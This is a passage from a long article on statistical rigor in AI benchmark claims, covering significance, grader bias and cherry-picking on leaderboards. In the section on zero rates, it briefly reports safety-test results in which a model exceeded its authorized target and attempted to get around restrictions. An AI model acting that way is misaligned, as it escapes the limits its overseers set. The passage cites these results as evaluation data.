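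The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not announcements of new models, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that reports no interval can also still reach the right conclusion. If one model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 50%, a significance test isn't needed to tell which is better.

### Forty tests in one announcement

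OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, has tables covering 40 tests, many with scores for rival models. The tables give one figure per model, with no interval or number of runs. OpenAI does describe several differences in how it ran the tests. For example, it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code on one coding benchmark. It also says that each score is the maximum across effort settings, which control how much work a model does on an answer.

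OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". On DeepSWE v1.1, one of the six coding tests in OpenAI's table, Astra scored 74.1%, compared with 73.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 72.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the software company Vellum, DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so each task is worth about 0.9 percentage points and Astra's lead over Gemini is about a third of a task.

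By Wang's rule of thumb, two models scoring near 74% on this test would need to differ by about 8 points to be told apart if each attempted every task once. OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, because passing or failing each of the 113 tasks once cannot produce a score of 74.1%. With enough attempts, the threshold might fall to between 2 and 4 points, but a 0.3-point lead would still be far too small.

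The claim about software engineering has support beyond DeepSWE. Astra also had the highest score on two of the five other coding tests, and a Claude model beat it by 0.2 to 1.1 points on the other three. Vellum considers the coding lead contested and points out that Meta had reported a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE. OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but its own table puts Astra fourth of six on an independent intelligence index, behind three Claude models.

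*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects scores, most of them reported by developers, for 34 models released up to March 2026. The top five models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other. OpenAI said the next version of Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

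The table uses Wang's rule to estimate how many tasks a test would need for each gap to be significant, assuming one attempt per task. The estimates for the three largest gaps also assume that the two models' results are unrelated, which probably overstates the number of tasks needed.

| Comparison | Gap | Tasks needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks) | 0.3 points | about 82,000 |
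| First over fifth place, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 1.3 points | about 3,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2.1 points | about 2,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2, Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 points | about 300 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks) | 6.7 points | about 180 |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.6 points | fewer than 50 |
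| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 32.1 points | fewer than 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench Science | 42.2 points | fewer than 30 |

The last three gaps are so large that sampling error can't plausibly explain them. Astra is much better than its predecessor at command-line work, reverse-engineering software (the subject of SRE-Bench) and scientific computing tasks. Its small leads over rivals are less certain. Vellum cites OpenAI's table as giving Claude Fable 5 a Terminal-Bench score of 42.0%, but OpenAI's page has 44.5%. Whether Vellum miscopied the figure or OpenAI revised it, the discrepancy is bigger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the same test.

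OpenAI disclosed that Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. On a test of 300 tasks, counting all nine as successes would raise the score by about 1.2 points, and counting them all as failures would lower it by about 1.8.

A reported rate of zero needs a similar check against the number of attempts. In one safety test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Even ten attempts would make that difference convincing. In another test, which measures how often a model tries to get around restrictions, the rates were 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.00% for Astra. If Astra's true rate were also 0.29%, OpenAI would need more than 1,000 attempts before a result of zero violations became surprising.

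### Five trials, and rivals' own figures

Anthropic's launch announcements are often vague about the size of a gain. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) first says that the models "show improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision", then lists things they have done, such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also opens in general terms, with "better results on demanding tasks".

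System cards, the long technical documents that accompany a release, give readers more of the information they need. Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarized the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic averaged its scores over five trials unless it noted otherwise. Averaging over five trials cuts the variance from prediction noise to a fifth. But Anthropic took competitors' scores from their cards instead of running those models itself, so differences in software, memory and time limits can affect the comparison, as the memory limit did in Anthropic's experiment with Terminal-Bench.

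Some of the score gaps in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 are too large for this to matter much. On the hardest part of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored about 31% at its maximum effort setting, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting. The card has a public changelog. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures and the effort level it had listed for Fable 5's best result on one test.

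In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 stated that the model "advances the frontier in coding". In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, 2.5 points below Fable 5. That drop is well within the noise for a single attempt at 113 tasks, so it doesn't show that the newer model was worse at programming, just as a gain of that size wouldn't show that it was better. In the same table, Fable 5.1 scored 11 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

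Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more restrained, describing the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, although Opus 5 scored higher on several tests in OpenAI's table. The phrase comes from a summary of the model's risks, where a claim of no increase also needs strong evidence. Overlooking a real gain in dangerous abilities is a type II error, and a test too small to detect such a gain can't rule it out.

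### Chemical and biological tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how AI developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They used the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of each test against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge a result, including its uncertainty and the number of runs. For most tests, two of them assessed the reporting independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object to their assessments.

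All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out human experts' scores, which the other two included. Google's report was also the least complete overall. It met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, even counting those it met only partially. OpenAI's met up to 11 of 20 and Anthropic's up to 11 of 23.

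The developers could have improved a good deal by copying each other, because 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, partially or fully, by at least one of them. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question and specifying what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion about the model's abilities.

One of Anthropic's tests had 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test of that size, two models that score near 50% and answer each question once would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A developer could therefore easily miss a large increase in what a model knows.

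The virology results include a hidden gain. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. More runs in that format would have produced a more precise but still misleading estimate of zero difference.

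These three reports were among the most detailed available, so they are probably better than average for the time. Developers wrote them before STREAM existed and may report more now.

### Rankings that allow ties

A league table has to put one model first, even if the top models are equally good. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into one score in its Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Sol as "on par" with GPT-6 Astra because both score 57. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, ranks above Claude Opus 5.5, at 59. A point on a combined index may mean more than a point on one small benchmark, but without a standard error a reader can't tell whether these two models differ.

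Some researchers let models share a rank, as Hariri and colleagues do. The software Arawjo describes groups together models that the data can't separate, and its summary can report that a model is tied for best.

Arawjo also measured how often a developer who just picks the top score would end up with an inferior prompt. He wrote eight prompts asking a small model to classify customer-support messages, ran them all on 120 messages, and treated the full results as the truth. He then drew random sets of 20 messages. The highest-scoring prompt on these sets was an inferior one 43% of the time. His software could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the 20-message draws, compared with 97% of draws with 80 messages.

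Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on German-language tasks for public administration. They also analysed their benchmark's statistical precision, the reliability of its automatic graders and its sensitivity to prompt wording. They concluded that no model is best on every criterion.

### When a language model grades the answers

About 17% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a language model to grade at least some answers. When a language model does the grading, a significance test can make a false finding more convincing. Arawjo shows this with 860 essays that American students learning English wrote on four topics. Six language models from different companies graded every essay on a five-point scale, and he averaged their grades.

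He checked the graders in the usual way, by comparing their grades with those of two trained people on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. Agreement was 0.66 by weighted kappa, a common measure, and researchers conventionally call that level "substantial". The models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), with essays about distance learning scoring 0.17 points below those about positive attitudes. But trained people had graded all 860 essays, and their grades showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).

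The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. Biases this small hardly affect a measure of agreement, which depends mostly on whether graders score good essays above bad ones. But they shift a topic's average score, and with around 200 essays per topic, the standard error is small enough that the shift can look like a real effect. A grader that scores one AI model's style slightly too high would create a false gain in the same way.

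The problem also occurs when answers are marked right or wrong rather than rated on a scale. In one simulation of this kind, agreement was 0.81 and about 37% of tests still gave a false positive.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another simulation, new instructions made an AI program's written feedback shorter and improved its quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader was biased toward long answers and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one, although its agreement with a human grader was 0.83.

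Arawjo corrects such grades with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

corrected average = average model grade for all answers + average of (human grade − model grade) for the answers that people also graded

The second term estimates the bias from a small sample, so the method also widens the interval to allow for error in that estimate. In the feedback example, correcting with 15 human grades for each version changed the estimated gain from −0.08 to 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. For the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of human-graded essays, and the corrected test found a difference between topics in 5.0% of them, which is the rate expected at the 0.05 threshold when there is no real difference.

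The models' grades are still useful after correction. If people grade n of N answers, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and model grades, the study is worth about as much as one with this many human grades:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the essay example, ρ² was 0.42 and topics averaged 215 essays, so using 30 human grades with the correction gave an estimate about as precise as 47 human grades alone would have. The correction depends on choosing those 30 essays at random. Researchers also have to develop the grader on other essays, because adjusting it until it matches the 30 human grades would make its bias look smaller than it is.

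### Which of MBI's habits recur

AI benchmarks, like sports science studies, can have samples that are too small for the differences people want to detect. The coach's standard error was 2.2 times the smallest important gain of 1 cm. On DeepSWE, with one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, twice the size of a 2-point lead. The benchmark is therefore about as bad at measuring a 2-point lead as the coach's experiment is at measuring a 1 cm gain, even though it has 113 tasks and the coach has 20 athletes. AI developers have better ways to fix this, since they can run more attempts and write more tasks.

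AI developers also make broad, confident claims on mixed evidence, like the sports scientists who wrote that a treatment worked because its MBI result was "likely beneficial". But MBI's terms were tied to calculated probabilities, and "best model" is not. Most readers will also know that a launch page is partly advertising, whereas "likely beneficial" appeared in journal articles as the result of an analysis.

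AI comparisons also rely on default thresholds, but more loosely. Most MBI researchers kept the spreadsheet's trivial range of 0.2 standard deviations. OpenAI's tables don't specify a smallest important gap, so readers may simply assume that the higher score wins. The closest match to MBI's labels appears when researchers check automatic graders. They use a conventional scale to label a kappa of 0.61 "substantial agreement", then treat the phrase as permission to trust the grades. Like MBI's "likely", the label seems to answer the question the researcher cares about, but the number behind it measures something else.

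These announcements don't use MBI's formal rule, but their bare rankings are even more lenient. A bare ranking puts one model ahead of another for any difference in score, so one of two equally good models will almost always appear better. Suppose that a gap of 1 point on DeepSWE matters and that each model attempts each task once. Under MBI, Astra's 0.3-point lead over Gemini would be "unclear", and no lead below about 6 points would get a positive verdict. Astra's 6.7-point lead over Fable 5.1, with a p-value of about 0.12, would make Astra "likely better", which is the kind of verdict statisticians objected to in sports science.

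The evidence for these parallels is more limited than the evidence about MBI. Lohse and colleagues recorded how strong a label researchers using MBI required, whereas the figures from Bean and colleagues show how often researchers reported statistics, but not how big a gap they needed before calling one model better. The announcements and system cards come from a few companies, and the comparison of Google's 2025 report with STREAM covers only its chemical and biological tests. When an interval is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer calculated one or why it isn't there. The system card for Fable 5 is more than 250 pages long, and a short web page can't include all of it.

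None of this shows how often reported gains are false. Lohse and colleagues could calculate MBI's error rates because the method has fixed rules, but announcements that name a "best" model don't state a rule that anyone could simulate. Readers can check individual leads with Wang's rule if they know the accuracy and the number of tasks. OpenAI's tables give the accuracy but not the number of tasks, which for DeepSWE came from Vellum.

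## Picking the best of many results

Readers can use Wang's rule to check whether chance could easily produce a given lead between two models, but the rule assumes that nobody chose the models for their scores. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score is probably lucky, even if the test is fair and every standard error is correct.

### The luckiest of ten

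Suppose a developer trains ten equally accurate variants of a model and tests each one once. By chance, some score above their true accuracy and some below, and the top score is nearly always too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score exceeds the true accuracy by 1.54 standard errors on average.

On a 500-question test, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 1.79 points. The best of ten would therefore score about 2.8 points too high if each variant answered its own set of questions. But all ten normally answer the same questions, and an unusually easy set raises every score without helping any one variant to win. Wang's rule implies that the scores have a correlation of about 0.5, so only the other half of the variance affects which variant comes first:

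expected lead over the average variant = 1.54 × 1.79 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 1.9 points

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of variants.

| Variants tested | Excess of the top score, independent errors | Lead over the average variant, shared 500-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 |

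Variants of one model often resemble each other more than unrelated models do. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten would lead by only 0.9 points.

In the earlier example of two models tested on 500 questions, model B led model A by 2.4 points. If B's developer had picked it as the top scorer of ten variants, each only as good as A, we would expect a lead of about 2 points. The chance of a statistically significant lead would be about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

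The problem is worse on small tests. Arawjo imagines a developer who must choose among eight models and five prompts using 30 questions. If all 40 combinations had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the highest score would exceed the average by roughly 11 points, or more than three questions.

### What a fresh test removes

The winner was lucky only on the questions that the developer used to choose it. On 500 new questions, its expected score is its true accuracy, so the 2-point advantage disappears on average. The new score has a standard error of 1.8 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The developer has to publish the new score whatever it is, because publishing the better of the two would be selecting again.

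Testing many variants is still a sensible way to find a good one. If the ten variants' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer would lead the average by about 2.5 points. Of that lead, 1.5 points would be luck, and 1 point would be real and would persist on a fresh test.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The top model's score differed between the halves by 2.4 points on average. The effect is larger on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so they also estimated it for the full leaderboards. These estimates ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points, with the highest on a test of only 50 questions.

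On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, two systems tied for first at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. This comparison is rough because each previous record was also the best of many scores and so probably too high. With 173 entries, luck inflates the top score even if no developer misbehaves and each submits one system and runs it once.

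*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) compares one entrant's scores on the public and private parts of the test data in a competition on muscle ultrasound images. The paper reports that the best of about 20 corrections improved the public score by 0.00921 but made the private score 0.00025 worse. Public scores were still informative overall. Across 65 comparisons, the public and private effects had a correlation of 0.81 and pointed in the same direction 45 times.

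### Where the choices are made

Developers make many choices before a score reaches a launch page, and each one is an opportunity to select a lucky result.

**Seeds and checkpoints.** Different runs of one model have independent prediction noise, so the best of ten runs would score too high by the full 1.54 standard errors. On the 30 questions of AIME, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, that is about 9 points. Choosing the best of several checkpoints has a similar effect, although neighbouring checkpoints are more alike. Developers also search for good training settings. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated such searches 20 times on each of their tasks and found that the search added about as much variance as the random starting weights. The total variance was about as large as the typical improvement in published records.

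Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, depending on the subject and search method. Part of that gap was real, because the reference was close to a plain average of the shortlisted prompts. When they instead chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the reported score fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points, averaged over ten such splits. This drop is a better guide to the size of the false gain.

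*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 17 models under six agent harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some models suited some harnesses better than others, and this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A developer who picked the best of the six harnesses for its own model would gain about 4.4 points on average from this effect alone. Customers who use that harness get the gain too, but it doesn't show that the model is better than a rival tested with an arbitrary harness. OpenAI also selects among results when it publishes GPT-6 Astra's maximum score across effort settings, though a higher setting often does improve the answers.

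Suppose two equally good models take 40 independent benchmarks of 500 questions each, and one developer publishes only the ten results that most favor its model. That model would appear to lead on all ten, by more than 2 points on average. OpenAI showed some restraint in its table for Astra, which includes three coding tests on which a Claude model did better.

A developer can also choose which of a competitor's published scores to compare against. Claude Opus 4.5's two Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, from different harnesses, were 5.7 points apart, so a rival that quoted the lower score instead of the higher one would increase its lead by that much.

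MBI offered researchers similar opportunities, because a typical paper had 30 tests from which its authors could choose what to emphasize.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and reported that some companies tested many variants of their models privately without having to publish all the scores.

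Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Sixteen more on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also simulated how much a company could gain by publishing only its best variant. Their figures are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Their experiment on the real site is more informative. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. With that much noise, publishing the better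 of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but that gap may include a real difference in quality.

Arena, the site's operator, replied that any company could test variants before release and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combined the effect of finding a variant that really is better, which a benchmark should help companies do, with the effect of picking one that was lucky.

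The operator is right about that distinction, and later work supports its estimate. Messing calculated that the best of 27 equally good variants would gain 45 points with about 163 votes per model, but only 10 points with 3,464 votes, the median at launch. A model with a 10-point advantage wins about 51.4% of contests instead of 50%.

New votes work like a fresh test only if they outweigh the old ones. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena said it would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. If Arena pooled those votes with 3,000 from the testing period, three fifths of the original bias would remain.

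The reply also leaves the question of disclosure open. Arena stressed in its first response that it publishes scores only for released models. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that this did not address companies testing dozens of variants and keeping the other scores private. Readers can't tell how much to discount a company's score unless they know how many variants it tried.

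New data also can't correct a bias that the old and new tests share. Messing estimated that if a single language model replaced the human voters, the best of 27 variants would still gain 41 points with 3,464 votes per model. A company could select the variant that benefits from the grading model's bias, and the same bias would affect scores on the next set of questions.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants raised the required lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

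They applied this to 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Before they allowed for hidden selection, only three leads were significant. One of those would no longer be significant if the provider had tried just three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.0 standard errors remained significant with 27 variants if the correlation was at least 0.56.

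### Why significant leads are too large

Selection also happens when a developer tests a single model but publishes the result only if it is significant. On the 500-question test, a lead must exceed 3.5 points to reach p < 0.05. If the true lead is 1 point, any published lead will be more than 3.5 times as large as the true one.

| True lead | Chance of a significant lead | Average lead when significant |
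|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 4.3 points |
| 3 points | 39% | 4.8 points |
| 6 points | 92% | 6.3 points |

A reader who sees a significant lead of 4 or 5 points can't easily tell whether the true lead is 3 points or 1. When the true lead is 1 point, about one significant result in 15 would favour the worse model. The exaggeration almost disappears when the true lead is 6 points, because nearly every result is then significant. If developers published every comparison, significant or not, the average published lead would equal the true lead at any sample size.

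### When many small leads add up

A gain can be convincing even if no single benchmark establishes it. Suppose model B leads model A by 2 points on each of eight 500-question benchmarks, with both models scoring near 80%. On any one benchmark, the standard error is 1.79 points and p is about 0.26. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average lead is 1.79/√8, or 0.63 points, and p falls to about 0.002. Even if we ignore the sizes of the leads, one of two equally good models would win all eight benchmarks less than 1% of the time.

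Correlation between the benchmarks' errors weakens this argument. If every pair of leads has errors with correlation ρ, then for k benchmarks:

standard error of the average lead = 1.79 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With eight benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 1.1 points and p is about 0.07. The eight benchmarks provide only as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because at that correlation the standard error cannot fall below about 1 point.

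A better model should do better on many tests, but correlated errors can produce the same pattern. Errors are correlated when benchmarks take questions from the same sources, or when the same grader, prompt format or harness favours one model on all of them. For example, if eight programming tests use a harness that suits model B, B could lead on all eight but lose that lead with another harness.

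Adding a small benchmark to a composite score can make the composite less precise, unless the small benchmark gets less weight. Yang and Chen analysed five versions of a small model on two tests, GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042. When they weighted the two scores equally, GSM8K contributed about 91% of the random variation in the average.

The argument also depends on seeing all the benchmarks, or at least a set that someone chose before knowing the results. If two equally good models are compared on 16 independent benchmarks, each will lead on about eight, and either developer could publish a table showing only the benchmarks where its own model leads.

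## Choosing a rule: the cost of error and better methods

The strongest argument for MBI starts from the fact that some decisions can't wait for conclusive evidence, such as a coach's plan for next season or a company's choice of a language model it needs this month. If a new training method is cheap, almost certainly harmless and quite possibly useful, a sensible coach will try it on weak evidence. A coach who insisted on p < 0.05 would usually keep the old routine even when the new one was better, because studies with ten athletes per group rarely produce a significant result.

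Whether to try the method depends on what each outcome is worth. If all benefits count the same and all harms count the same, the coach should adopt a free treatment when:

chance of benefit × value of a benefit > chance of harm × cost of a harm

MBI gave an 81% chance of benefit and a 4.5% chance of harm, so the coach should adopt the jump training unless a harm would be more than 18 times as bad as a benefit would be good. The more sceptical prior gave 48% and 6%, which lowers the limit to about eight times. Either limit favours trying a different jumping routine for a few weeks.

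The clinical limits in MBI, now called magnitude-based decisions, suit only one weighting of harm against benefit. Someone who adopts a treatment at exactly a 25% chance of benefit and a 0.5% risk of harm is treating a harm as 50 times as bad as a benefit is good. The method's thresholds aren't derived from the consequences of any decision. In 2020 Hopkins acknowledged that the 0.5% limit was "divorced from consideration of costs", and he left decision theory, which would weigh the chances against rewards and costs, outside the scope of his 2022 article.

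### Two models at the same price

In the earlier example, model B led model A by 2.4 points on 500 questions, with a p-value of 0.18. Under a flat prior, B has about a 9% chance of truly being worse. If the two models cost the same and the company uses neither yet, it should choose B. Averaged over the possible true gaps, B's accuracy would be 0.07 points below that of the better model, while A's would be about 2.5 points below.

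This calculation doesn't involve a significance threshold. Always choosing the higher-scoring model gives a false positive rate of nearly 100%, but a company loses nothing from these errors because the two models are equally good.

Wrongly choosing B does harm when switching to it costs money. Suppose the company already uses A, and switching to B would cost as much as a 2-point gain in accuracy is worth. Under a flat prior, the expected gain is 2.4 points, so the company should switch. But if true gaps between comparable models typically have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gain is only 1.3 points, and the company should stay with A.

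A commenter on Lakens's 2018 post made a related argument, that when money is short, MBI could help researchers decide whether a small exploratory study justifies a large confirmatory one. This use is reasonable because a mistake wastes at most one study, as long as researchers treat "likely beneficial" as a reason to run the larger study and not as the result of that study.

### Why a public claim needs stronger evidence

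If the company publicly claims that B is better, readers who already use A would have to pay to switch. If the models are equally good, those readers waste their money, while the company loses nothing. Readers can't account for this risk without knowing how uncertain B's lead is.

The company also knows that its result came from a single comparison of two models, which it had no reason to bias. A reader of a developer's announcement sees a result that the developer chose to publish, perhaps after testing many variants, so the 9% chance of a mistake does not apply.

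Choosing B also commits the company only to the view that B is the better bet. That view would be true even if the two models later turned out to be equal, although the claim "B is better" would then be false. The company could accurately write that B scored 2.4 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 5.9 points, and that it chose B because the prices were the same. A coach could likewise adopt the jump training and tell colleagues that the study of twenty athletes was inconclusive.

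### When missing a difference costs more

In safety tests, by contrast, missing a real difference is often worse than reporting a false one. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model is better than the old one at a dangerous task, using 100 questions of which each model gets about half right. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points. If the new model's true accuracy is 10 points higher, a significance test will miss the increase about half the time. A developer who reported "no significant increase" as evidence of no increase would make the same mistake as a sports scientist who reads p = 0.27 as "no effect".

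A better rule requires the developer to support a claim of safety by naming the smallest increase that would matter, say 5 points, and showing that the true increase is smaller. If missing such an increase would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should treat the model as more dangerous unless the chance of an increase that large is below about 5%. On a 100-question test, the new model would pass only if it scored at least 3.2 points lower than the old one. If the two models were equally capable, the rule would raise a false alarm about three quarters of the time.

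That is a high rate, but the developer can reduce it by writing more questions. With about 620 questions, a comparison of two equally capable models would pass 80% of the time. The reversed rule therefore gives a developer who hopes to find no increase a reason to run a large test, whereas under the usual significance rule a small test helps that developer.

Clinical MBI has a similar structure. Hopkins calls its test for harm a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an old one. Clinical MBI is a better model for safety testing than the non-clinical version that most sports scientists used, because it sets a strict limit on harm and a lenient limit on benefit.

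Statistical precision doesn't help if the test doesn't show what the model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can seriously underestimate a model's abilities if they use poor prompts or default settings. It also suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk, instead of the average accuracy that suits ordinary comparisons.

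### Testing against the smallest important gap

Researchers can keep MBI's focus on the size of an effect without accepting its error rates. Lakens considers that focus MBI's main achievement and is surprised that Batterham and Hopkins never cited the existing methods with the same aim. He recommends three of them: minimal-effects tests, equivalence tests and Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence.

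All three need a smallest important effect, and Lakens shows how to base one on evidence. He imagines a study comparing runners' discomfort in sneakers and in running shoes. Earlier research found that people begin to say they feel "a little better" or "a little worse" when their rating changes by about 12 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, so he treats any smaller difference as trivial.

A **minimal-effects test** asks whether a gap is large enough to matter:

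1. Choose the smallest important gap, δ. For the two models, this is 1 point.
2. Assume that B's true lead is no more than δ.
3. Calculate (observed lead − δ)/standard error. Here that is (2.4 − 1)/1.79, or 0.78.
4. Find the probability of a value at least that large, which is 0.22.
5. Claim a lead of more than 1 point only if this probability is below 0.05.

An **equivalence test** checks whether the gap is small enough to ignore. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that B leads by at least 1 point and one against the hypothesis that A does. The company can call the models equivalent only if it rejects both hypotheses. Lakens notes that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends equivalence testing.

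The table applies these tests to the 2.4-point lead.

| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | p-value | Supported at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better by more than 1 point | B's lead is 1 point or less | 0.22 | no |
| The models are within 1 point of each other | the gap is 1 point or more, in either direction | 0.78 | no |
| B is less than 1 point worse than A | A leads by 1 point or more | 0.03 | yes |

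The company can't say that B is meaningfully better or that the models are equivalent. It can say that B is not meaningfully worse, which is all it needs to choose B at the same price. The 90% interval for B's lead, from −0.5 to 5.3 points, supports the same three conclusions because it extends both below and above 1 point but not as far as −1.

The tests differ from MBI mainly in what a researcher may claim afterwards. Under either approach, a researcher can reject the hypothesis that A is meaningfully better. MBI then allows the researcher to call B "likely better", but with separate tests, that rejection alone does not justify the claim.

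Hopkins considers a minimal-effects test too demanding because it rarely detects an effect exactly equal to the smallest important one. But at the sample size he recommends for MBI, the test would detect an effect twice the smallest important one half the time, and an effect three times the smallest important one 95% of the time. For the two models, that sample size would be about 4,300 questions. About 2,500 questions would give an 80% chance, instead of 95%, of showing that B leads by more than 1 point when its true lead is 3 points.

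Equivalence is harder to show, since even tied scores on 500 questions would not be enough. The company could have calculated this before running the test.

### Hopkins's later position

In his 2022 article, Hopkins recommends three replacements for significance tests: testing whether effects are substantial or non-substantial, comparing the confidence interval with the smallest important effect, and calculating Bayesian probabilities with a very weak prior. He regards all three as effectively equivalent and says researchers should use them instead of tests of zero effect, not alongside them.

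He calls an effect decisively substantial only if it is at least "very likely" to be substantial, which is the same as passing a minimal-effects test at the 0.05 level. He calls an effect decisively trivial only if its 95% interval lies entirely inside the trivial range, which is a little stricter than using the 90% interval of an ordinary equivalence test. He and Lakens therefore recommend nearly the same procedure for decisive findings.

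Hopkins also now says that researchers who worry about errors across many effects can use stricter thresholds, which *Progressive Statistics* had advised against.

He still keeps the weaker labels, and suggests describing a "likely" effect as having "good evidence" and a "possible" one as having "modest" or "some" evidence. Model B's 78% chance of a meaningful lead would therefore count as good evidence, even though p is 0.22 in the minimal-effects test. In 2020 he had considered halving all of MBI's probability thresholds, which would have raised the recommended sample size from about a third of the conventional size to about half. He decided against it, partly because more results from small studies would have been unclear and so harder to publish. That gives authors a reason to prefer the existing thresholds, but it doesn't make a "likely" result more reliable.

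### Reporting more than one prior

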